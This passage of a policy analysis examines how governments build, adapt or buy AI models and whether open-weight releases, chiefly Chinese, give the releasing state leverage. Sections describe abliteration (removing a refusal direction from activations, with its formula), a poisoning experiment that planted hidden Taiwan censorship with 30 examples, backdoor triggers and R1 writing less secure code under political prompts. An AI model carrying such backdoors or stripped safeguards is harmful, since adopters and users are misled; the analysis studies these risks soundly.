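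Switzerland built the most open of these public models. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on. The Swiss research programme behind Apertus started in 2023, so DeepSeek's release did not prompt it.

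Apertus performs well below the frontier. But the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model outperformed Meta's Llama Scout at this task.

### Banning the app and running the weights

On 30 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea blocked DeepSeek on official devices on 6 February, following Australia and Taiwan (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*), and Canada restricted the app on government devices the same month. South Korea's privacy regulator also had new downloads of the app suspended from mid-February until late April.

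On 29 January, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek for official work. But the next day, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

Both decisions follow from where the data goes. DeepSeek's app and API send users' questions to the company's servers in China, where the company can store them and Chinese authorities can demand them. But a ministry can run downloaded weights on its own machines, even without an internet connection. If an Indian or American company hosts the weights, the questions go to that company and come under its country's laws.

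Hosting a model locally keeps data from going to its developer, but the model can still give slanted answers about Chinese politics, write insecure code or contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. ORF Middle East notes that a permissive licence removes none of these risks, since the developer keeps the training data and methods private. An AI agent with access to email or the web could also send data out from a local server. A government that bans the app but runs the weights therefore still has to test the model and restrict what it can connect to.

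### The second round of 2026

South Korea revised its plans again in 2026, and its officials cited both closed and open models as reasons. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, Korean users lost access along with everyone else, despite the two countries' alliance (심, 2026, *AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유*). On 20 July, four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, used K3 as an example when he warned that Korea could become dependent on foreign AI (오, 심 and 윤, 2026, *美 턱밑까지 추격한 中 AI…'키미 쇼크'에 韓도 프론티어 AI 승부수*). He said at the same press conference that America was closing its models and that China might eventually do so too. He also said that frontier models are "almost like nuclear weapons" (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

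In October the ministry announced a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators and 800 billion won is for training data. The state would take equity in the project, and the companies would have to match its investment. The vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, attributed the change to the April preview of Claude Mythos, which he said had moved global competition into a different phase. The new model, however, is intended to compete with the leading Chinese open models.

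The sum is large for Korea but small compared with what frontier development requires. With matching private money it comes to about $7 billion, while Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier effort by allied democracies was $500 billion over four years. Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, according to figures cited by The Korea Times. A Vera Rubin chip is several times faster than a Hopper, but 10,000 of them would still be a small cluster by the standards of the leading companies. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* against taking middle powers' big announcements as evidence that they understand what AI progress requires, and Korea's programme seems open to that criticism.

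The older contest continues, with less ambitious aims. Bae told the National Assembly in October that the contest should bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use worldwide, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). This suggests that Korea's own models are still worse than ones its companies can download for free. Bae defends the contest by arguing that industry doesn't always need a huge model and that cost, speed, security and specialisation matter too. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both projects can last, because companies and public bodies would probably prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, criticised the government's explanation that AI had advanced faster than expected. He wrote that American and Chinese models were already improving when the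 contest began, and that Korea lacked a strategy.

The frontier programme was not yet certain in early December 2026. 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026) reported that it depended on parliament's vote on the 2027 budget that month, after which the ministry would hold a tender and could name a winner in February. The contest's two finalists were also due to be named in February, and development of the frontier model was due to start in March.

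Elsewhere, the events of 2026 alarmed governments but led to fewer new model programmes. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations led Germany's central bank to call for European access. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the country's central bank and payment operators on 23 April. Singapore's minister Tan Kiat How told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and could not assume it would get future models early. These governments were trying to obtain a model or defend against one, which costs much less than building one. The European Commission had announced the EU's Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025, before these events.

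### How many governments build, adapt or buy

The best available count is the CNAS index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China that put public resources into domestic computing, models or data for reasons of national interest. It listed one project in January 2023 and 184 in June 2026, across 67 countries and the EU. Governments started 51 of these in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The surge followed R1, but also a change of government in Washington and general growth in AI spending, so the totals are weak evidence of how much DeepSeek contributed.

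About a third of the projects concern models:

| How the project gets its model | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains it from scratch | 17 | 21 |
| Builds on an existing model, at least in part | 23 | 25 |
| Doesn't disclose its method or base | 10 | About 17 |
| Total | 50 | About 63 |

Among the projects that disclose what they do, slightly more adapt existing models than build their own, but the undisclosed projects could reverse this. CNAS also states that about 40% of model projects are from scratch, whereas 21 out of 63 is 33%. The two figures agree if the higher one includes the four projects that, in January, trained some models from scratch and adapted others, since 25 out of 63 is 40%.

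About two-thirds of from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The index counts each project once, whether it is a serious national effort or a small language model. If a model project's budget is public, it must be at least $250,000 for the project to be included.

The January data also show which models governments adapt. A project can use several, so the 23 projects account for 36 uses:

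| Base model | Developer | Uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI, United States | 3 |
| Other | – | 1 |

Chinese models are much less common in the index than in often-cited download statistics, but their share is growing. Qwen gained one new project in each quarter of 2025, and by June 2026 projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE used it. The Chinese company 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's national model. Llama was in 14 projects in June, the same number as in January. The index dates each project by its launch, which can hide a later change of base model. For example, it lists SEA-LION as a Qwen project from 2023, although SEA-LION adopted Qwen two years later.

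According to its methodology document, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes contracts for ordinary commercial services, even when the supplier has fine-tuned them, so it cannot be used to count the governments that simply buy AI. Buying is probably the most common choice by far, since a ministry can subscribe to a chatbot without any national programme, and governments that build or adapt models generally buy commercial services as well. Projects that count as sovereign also involve a good deal of buying. In the first half of 2026, 80% of new projects were for infrastructure, and Nvidia supplies the accelerators for at least 45% of all infrastructure projects in the index.

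## Whether open releases strengthen the releasing state or the adopters

Publishing a model's weights mostly strengthens the states that adopt the model. The releasing state gains goodwill and a following among developers, but little leverage over an adopter unless the adopter also buys its cloud services or is waiting for its next model.

People who think the releasing state gains more point to six possible sources of influence: developers' habits, political content in the weights, hidden flaws, demand for the state's chips and cloud services, a say in setting standards, and diplomatic credit. The value of each depends on what the state can still do to an adopter after the model has been downloaded.

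### What the download figures count

Most of the evidence that Chinese models are spreading comes from Hugging Face. Estimates of China's share of downloads there range from 17% to 56%, depending on who counts and how.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records for 851,000 models of every kind. It counts one download per user per day and, for recent trends, leaves out models more than a year old, because old models collect automatic downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows only about 1,500 leading language models. Hugging Face published its own count in March 2026.

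| Count | Period | What it covers | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | Downloads of models under a year old | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | Downloads | 41% | – |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | Downloads of leading language models | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand | February 2026 | New models adapted from existing ones | 70% | – |
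| Lambert and Brand | January 2026 | Text processed by the top ten open models on OpenRouter | 72.7% | – |

The figure in the first row is low partly because it counts a repackaged model under whoever repackaged it. Unaffiliated users account for 33.8% of that count, and many of their uploads are probably compressed copies of Chinese or American models. All the shares are based on where a model's developer is located, so they don't measure how much Kenya or Indonesia relies on China.

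The trend in downloads is clearer than the totals. By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. But Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total, and without it Chinese models would trail American ones with about 208 million.

Alibaba claims far more downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports the company's figure of 3 billion in six months. Qwen had 154 million downloads on Hugging Face in February, its strongest month until then, and six months at that pace would total about 920 million. Alibaba may be including downloads from other sites and of repackaged versions.

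Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a model for an automatic test adds to the total each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for serving models, whose tests keep downloading an old model that hardly anyone uses. This inflates the totals of small models most. Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Downloads can also understate use, since a ministry that downloads a model once and serves a million citizens from its own copy counts as one download.

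OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, does record use. But Longpre and colleagues distrust its figures because its users are a narrow group and its traffic leans towards models that have no API elsewhere. In the CNAS index, Llama was well ahead of Qwen among government projects, where use matters most for this question.

### Developer habit and derivative models

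A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting another. According to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives in August 2026 and Google's models had 82,506, and developers were adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day. A developer who knows a model family's quirks and has built tools around it has a reason to keep using it. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that popular open models also determine which languages software supports well and which countries' companies set technical defaults.

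Developers have switched base models quickly, though. European models, mainly Mistral's, were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and for 4% two years later. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and has since fallen to 11%. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes the popularity of Chinese models mainly to their being the smartest open models available, an advantage that a better release from elsewhere would end. American releases can still find users. Lambert and Brand set download targets for models by size, and calculate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super drew 17 to 20 times their target, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell short of its own.

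Chinese developers are the best example of how little control a releasing state keeps over open models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many of them built their first models on Meta's Llama. Llama helped them become competitors, and the US government had no way to take it back.

The evidence from Africa is mostly reporting on individual developers. Human Progress' *China's AI is surging across Africa* quotes a New York Times account of thousands of developers turning to Chinese models for the best system at the lowest cost, including entrepreneurs in Kenya who streamline legal services and others in Nigeria who make teaching tools for schools. In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower, a model for several languages, started with Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in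 Africa*, explains that Gemma's small models cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run, could fit on phones and handled speech, which matters where many people cannot read. AI Singapore made the opposite switch with SEA-LION, from Gemma to Qwen.

A developer who switches models has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing, but keeps the training data, which is often the scarcest input for a language such as Luganda. The releasing state can do nothing to make switching harder after release. Alibaba published Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants its rights irrevocably, and DeepSeek published R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

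### Political content in the weights

China's rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Before a public launch, a provider must submit 2,000 test questions, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by CEIAS, a Central European institute for research on Asia. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, by refusing or by staying within approved limits, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A company that sells a model at home and publishes the same weights abroad therefore exports the results of training it to meet these rules, whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it as propaganda.

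Some of the censorship in Chinese chatbots comes from filters on the company's servers, which don't apply to downloaded models. But Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that DeepSeek-R1 also censors when users run it themselves. They asked it 30 questions in each of 96 categories that are sensitive in China, and it censored every answer in 66 of them. Instead of refusing, it usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock reply praising China. The researchers also collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored, and found that it censored 81% of them in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Censorship varied a good deal even among DeepSeek's own models. V3 censored only 13% of the same English questions, and the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored 0.3% or less.

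The effect can extend to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. On sensitive topics such as human rights, Kimi K2.5 switched to the Chinese government's official phrasing in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. On the ten topics where this was most common, the rate across all four models was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. CEIAS ran the tests through OpenRouter, where a host can add its own instructions, so a local copy might behave differently.

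*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the later stages in which a developer shapes how a model answers. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China before post-training (−0.15 on the study's scale) and clearly favourable afterwards (+2.91). Yi 1.5, another Chinese model, moved slightly in the opposite direction. The study cannot show whether Alibaba intended the change.

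A government can also influence models it had no part in releasing. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* describes research in *Nature* that found text from Chinese state-linked media in AI training data and evidence that this text affects chatbots' answers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. An adopter that replaces Qwen with an American model therefore removes only part of the pro-Beijing slant.

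### How far retraining removes it

Many people who want an uncensored model download an "abliterated" one. At each step, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers compare the average h for two kinds of request, such as harmful and harmless ones. The difference gives a direction, v (scaled to length 1), and the edit takes it out:

**h′ = h − α(h · v)v**

Here h · v measures how far h points along v, and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1 the edit removes the direction exactly.

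The effect of abliteration depends on which requests were used to find the refusal direction it removes. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested a standard abliterated version of a recent Qwen model on a single desktop graphics card. The edited model no longer refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but it still affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The position on Taiwan remained because the standard edit targets refusals of harmful requests and leaves political positions largely alone. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject, but the test is easy to repeat.

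Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, derived the direction from politically sensitive questions and matched harmless ones. After it was removed, three of four small models answered accurately, while the fourth made up incorrect accounts of historical events. Frank found that refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations of Qwen, while the answers leaned more heavily towards official narratives. A ministry that only checks whether a model refuses would conclude that the newest Qwen was less censored. The slant measurements are rough because another AI model scored the answers.

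Fine-tuning is more thorough. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about some 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues tried 10,000 questions on it, and it censored none of them. But some of its answers were wrong. One wrongly called the activist Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 protests. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer by starting its reasoning with a stock phrase, and GPT-4.1 rated the original more accurate than R1-1776 in 58% of cases.

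The easiest way to correct a slant is to give the model an instruction. Ko scored models from −1 (Beijing's position on Taiwan) to +1 (Taipei's), and a four-sentence instruction moved the abliterated Qwen to between +0.93 and +0.97. An agency can write such an instruction for a topic it has thought of, but this won't help with slants that nobody has noticed. Ko found one in an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Asked in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, the model gave "yes" a 91% probability. It gave "yes" 6% when the same question was written in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan.

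A political slant in an open-weight model gives the releasing state some influence over what users read, but after release the state cannot update copies on other people's servers, choose which users see the slant or stop them from correcting it. The influence matters most for a school system or a foreign ministry that relies on the model's account of world affairs, and hardly at all for a tax office. These studies measure how models answer but not whether the answers change anyone's mind.

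### Hidden flaws

A backdoor would give the releasing state more power than any slant, because it could harm an adopter that had no further dealings with the developer. Planting one seems easy. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a buyer who looked only at benchmarks would not have noticed the change.

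This experiment shows what a developer could do, but it is not evidence that a Chinese company has done it. The closest real case comes from the security company CrowdStrike, as summarised by CEIAS. R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and the likelihood of severe weaknesses rose by up to 50% when the prompt included politically sensitive context, such as a remark that the code was for use in Tibet. That could be sabotage, but a side effect of political training is a simpler explanation. In the Taiwan experiment, the planted answers also made the model censor other topics and skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

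To use a backdoor, the releasing state has to get the trigger into the model's input. If the model runs on an isolated server that processes tax returns, someone would have to submit a return containing the trigger. A programming assistant that reads web pages is much easier to reach. Using a backdoor would also risk the reputation of every model the state's companies had published, so the state would probably save it for a serious conflict.

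Adopters can inspect the weights of an open model but not those of a closed one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) located an internal feature in both R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, and tested how turning it up or down changed the models' answers. A backdoor with an unknown trigger would be harder to find because nobody would know what to look for. State evaluators such as CAISI test downloaded models for security weaknesses, but a clean result cannot rule out a backdoor.

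### Chips, cloud and the comparison with telecoms

A government that runs Qwen on its own servers pays Alibaba nothing. Rai reports that Alibaba earns money when customers rent its cloud, through which it sells Qwen to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that all of the Chinese developers' business plans will last.

A Chinese release can create demand for American chips, because most open models on Hugging Face run best on Nvidia hardware. Chinese developers now add support for Chinese chips, but so far mainly for data centres in China. In Africa, Nvidia and the telecoms company Cassava are building a reported $720 million network of AI data centres, beginning with 3,000 accelerators in South Africa. Developers could use them to run Chinese models such as Qwen.

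Amaka Yvonne Onyemenam, writing for the Atlantic Council, argues that infrastructure will decide the contest between American and Chinese AI in Africa, since both countries' models are good enough for many purposes. Huawei became a leading supplier of Africa's telecoms networks by offering finance, complete packages and fast construction rather than far better technology. Huawei Cloud is now deeply involved in Thailand's digital infrastructure and has made similar efforts in Malaysia and Indonesia. American companies also face infrastructure constraints. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, but the project stalled when the government balked at long-term financial guarantees and energy commitments.

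People who warn about Chinese models often compare them with Huawei's network equipment. The comparison fits a model on a Chinese cloud much better than a downloaded one:

| | Downloaded weights on the adopter's servers | Model on the developer's cloud | Telecoms equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the supplier see data? | No, unless software around the model sends it out | Yes | Possibly, through maintenance and updates |
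| Can the supplier cut off service? | No | Yes, at once | It can stop updates, repairs and spare parts |
| What does the adopter pay the supplier? | Usually nothing | Fees for use | The purchase price and years of support |
| What does replacement involve? | New weights, fine-tuning and tests | The same, plus moving data and connected software | New hardware across a country |

The releasing state's companies will gain more from a release if they can turn downloads into cloud contracts. An adopter can avoid most of the resulting dependence on those companies by choosing its cloud provider separately from its model. This requires staff and hardware, so poorer states are more exposed. Onyemenam adds that if frontier models pull far ahead again, access to the best one could matter more than avoiding dependence on a supplier.

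### Standards, diplomatic credit and Beijing's view

Widely used models spread technical ideas, but China gained no say over SK Telecom's products when the South Korean company borrowed a design from DeepSeek. Formal standards depend on who sits on the committees and who funds their work. A popular model may make a Chinese delegate more persuasive, but the delegate can't withdraw the published design from a country that votes against China.

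Beijing is trying to build formal international cooperation around its open releases. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in 2023, called for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time since it began in 2018. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes how China used the occasion to launch the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), commit itself to open-source models and promise AI as an "international public good". Xi warned of "new historical injustices" from unequal access, while Chinese state media accused Washington of building an "AI Iron Curtain".

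The message suits governments that lost access to American models in June, and open releases make it credible. But gratitude gives Beijing little leverage. A government can join WAICO for other reasons, or download Kimi K3 without joining. Beijing could ask for more if adopters feared losing future releases, but withholding them would damage the reputation for generosity that its diplomacy depends on.

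Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that state support played a substantial part in the growth of Chinese open models but was not the only cause. Developers also wanted credibility abroad, and successful open models put pressure on rivals. Baidu, whose chief executive had championed closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. It is unclear how much the state pays. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks Chinese industrial policy is probably involved but that outsiders cannot fully separate the companies' own money from subsidies.

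### Washington's view and the industry letter

American policy has concentrated on building the best model and selling it together with the hardware. President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Munga argues that Washington is neglecting the competition that is also under way over whose models the world uses, and that African developers would choose American open models if these served them better.

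The American AI Exports Program is Washington's main answer to Chinese competition abroad. Under it, groups of companies can offer foreign buyers a complete five-layer package, from chips to applications for fields such as health care, with government help on licences and finance. According to the Atlantic Council, a package is presumed American enough if at least 51% of its hardware layer, by value, is American. Firms from "countries of concern", such as China, may not supply any layer, and Americans must own most of the model's intellectual property. If a package uses an open-weight model, an American firm must provide the integration, fine-tuning, security and support. None of the criteria measures how good the model is. The programme thus seems to rest on the same assumption as Huawei's packages, that lasting influence comes from the hardware and services around a model.

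American industry has asked for more support for open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, had well over 200 signatories in a copy filed in August. It asks policymakers to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter admits that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that American leadership depends on spreading AI through the whole economy and that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider. The argument about lock-in implies that control passes from the developer to the adopter.

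Most signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell more chips if more organisations run their own models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the servers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models that others have trained. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups, which need cheap models. Hugging Face also signed, as did Interconnects AI, where Lambert and Brand work. These two are the main sources of download statistics, and they have an interest in showing that open models matter.

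The letter does not mention China, although restrictions on Chinese models would hurt many companies that host open models. It also asks officials not to confuse legitimate distillation with theft, a distinction that matters to any company that trains on another model's outputs. OpenAI signed, though it earns most of its money from closed models. Anthropic did not sign; it has accused Chinese developers of copying Claude and would lose sales to good open alternatives.

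## How dependable the supply of open-weight models is

A government keeps the weights it has downloaded even if their developer never publishes again. But it relies for newer models on companies that give away an expensive product for their own reasons, and on the Chinese and US governments continuing to let them.

### Why companies give models away

Publishing weights lets developers everywhere try a young company's model, even if the company has few foreign customers and no sales staff abroad. It also lets a Chinese company reach users despite foreign governments' distrust of servers in China. A company has less reason to publish as it gains customers, because rival hosts can sell its model without having paid to train it. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro for eleven days each before publishing the weights, which looks like a compromise between early revenue and reach.

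State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* describes how open releases also attract outside developers, whose tools and fine-tuning recipes make the model more useful. Open releases probably help with hiring too, since Chinese labs pay less than American ones and can offer researchers public credit instead. A company that can afford American salaries has less need to offer such credit, and one that worries about competitors studying its work may decide that the credit isn't worth the risk.

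Alibaba, Google and Amazon rent out servers and Nvidia sells chips, and free models increase demand for both. Lawfare compares China's open weights to the subsidised equipment in its earlier telecoms exports, which suppliers used to win customers and then sell them the costlier parts of the system. Companies have this reason to release free models only while enough of the models' users also buy their paid products. The reason is weaker for Moonshot and Zhipu, which have no cloud business on Alibaba's scale.

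Releasing weights can also hurt a leading rival, which may have to cut its prices. A company that is well behind loses little by doing this, because few people would have paid for its model. If it catches up, it could sell the model instead, and giving it away would mean losing that revenue. The supply may therefore be least secure when open models are closest to the frontier.

Governments encourage releases as well. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, concludes that China has gone "all in" on open source. Jamestown's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that China's 2025 "AI+" plan calls for helping developing countries build AI capabilities. Lawfare reports that Chinese cities compete to reward AI companies, and that Beijing offers computing vouchers. America's AI Action Plan also describes open-weight models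 as strategically valuable.

Companies lose their commercial reasons for releasing open weights at different times, but a government can restrict releases by all of them at once. At Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026, leaders of Chinese labs reported no official pressure to close their models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests that they may be too confident, because Beijing was already considering export restrictions.

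### Flagship models that companies kept back

Meta changed course most clearly. Its Llama models were the most common base for government projects, but it kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that Meta still publishes smaller models, such as Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal device.

The governments that had built on Llama kept the models they had, and some, including Singapore's, had already switched to others. They could manage without Meta's best new models because other companies were publishing better open-weight models than Llama. This would have been much harder if those companies had also stopped publishing them in the same year.

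Chinese developers have a mixed record on openness. Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 but kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. Alibaba offered earlier models in its top "Max" series, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service, but *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) refers to an open version of Qwen3.8-Max.

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published the weights later. On 22 October, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described them as downloadable, so the delay was less than three months. It may have been much shorter, since Hedlin already listed GLM-5.3 among the leading open-weight models on 24 September. A delay of this length adds to the lag but does not end the supply of open-weight models.

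Webster (2026) pointed out in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese developers to close their models, but the releases have continued. This record is a reason to discount confident predictions of closure, but it doesn't rule out a ban, since releases could continue until the day one was imposed.

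### China's draft export catalogue

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares this to the controls Washington had placed on Anthropic's models in June and then removed. China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that officials also asked companies about tighter oversight of foreign takeovers.

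The proposal that followed on 16 October was much milder towards open releases. China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies subject to export controls. It would add 40 technologies, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence to export the other 26. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern medicine and solar power.

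The AI technologies that companies could not export at all include:

- large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law
- high-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work
- AI that generates and alters malicious code

The restricted list is longer. It includes models trained on "important data", the category below core data, and AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities. It also includes methods for designing AI chips and the fast connections that join chips into large clusters. Agent technology is on the list if, for example, the system can break a job into 20 or more steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose among 200 outside tools, with minimum accuracy rates for each.

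Under the draft, companies could still sell access to their models through APIs, websites and apps without a licence, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. The draft also does not cover small versions that run on a user's own device, or technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. According to the announcement by China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026), companies have had to register since 16 October before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. Each registration lists the exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and expected price.

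A takeover helps explain the focus on ownership. The company behind Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Beijing prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. According to 荣, the case pushed China to build a more formal control system. Open releases were not the main problem in a case like this, because they give everyone the technology without giving any one foreign company ownership of it.

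### Whether a new top model would need a licence

According to 荣, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions: its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The computing threshold is high. A common rule of thumb for training is

**operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens**

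Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 160 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Reinforcement learning would add to the total number of operations, but a model of K3's size could well stay below this threshold.

It would still need a licence, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten. The third condition covers almost any model a government would want as a replacement for its best one. It is also the vaguest condition, since a model can be in the top ten on one ranking but not another.

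Both of these models are safe because their weights are already public. The developer of a new one would need a licence but should get it automatically. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that automatic licensing would cover future open-source releases. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a state-media account, describes the procedure as close to filing the form and exporting at once. The treatment of the main cases is as follows:

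| Case | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Weights published before the rules take effect | No licence |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Restricted, unpublished model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Access through an API, website or app | No licence |
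| Model trained on "core data" | No export |

The fourth row matters to a state that wants a private copy of a closed Chinese model. The commerce ministry confirmed that installing a restricted model locally in another country counts as a technology export, according to 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026). Such a state would depend on a licensing official in Beijing, unlike someone who downloads public weights.

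Early experience with registration supports the official account. 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by 22 October. In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the 2-trillion threshold because it is a further-trained K3.

The draft still gives Beijing a new way to control releases. The ministry will know about a release in advance, and it could stop the next one just by withdrawing automatic licensing. The "core data" rule may be even easier to use, because outsiders cannot check what a company trained on. Officials could also refuse a licence because of a model's hacking ability. GLM-5.3 is good at building attacks, and they might decide that the weights of a model like that contain the prohibited malicious-code technology. Moonshot gave its own safety reasons for removing cyber-related data from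 K3.1 Pro's training, but developers that want to get a licence easily now have a further incentive to do the same. If others follow, open models will keep improving at office work but will offer less to governments that want them for cyber defence.

Automatic licences could also become a diplomatic tool. 玉渊谭天 states that members of WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, will get extra help with technology exports for joint work. This help gives other states a reason to join that gratitude for past releases does not. None of WAICO's 29 founding signatories was a major Western democracy.

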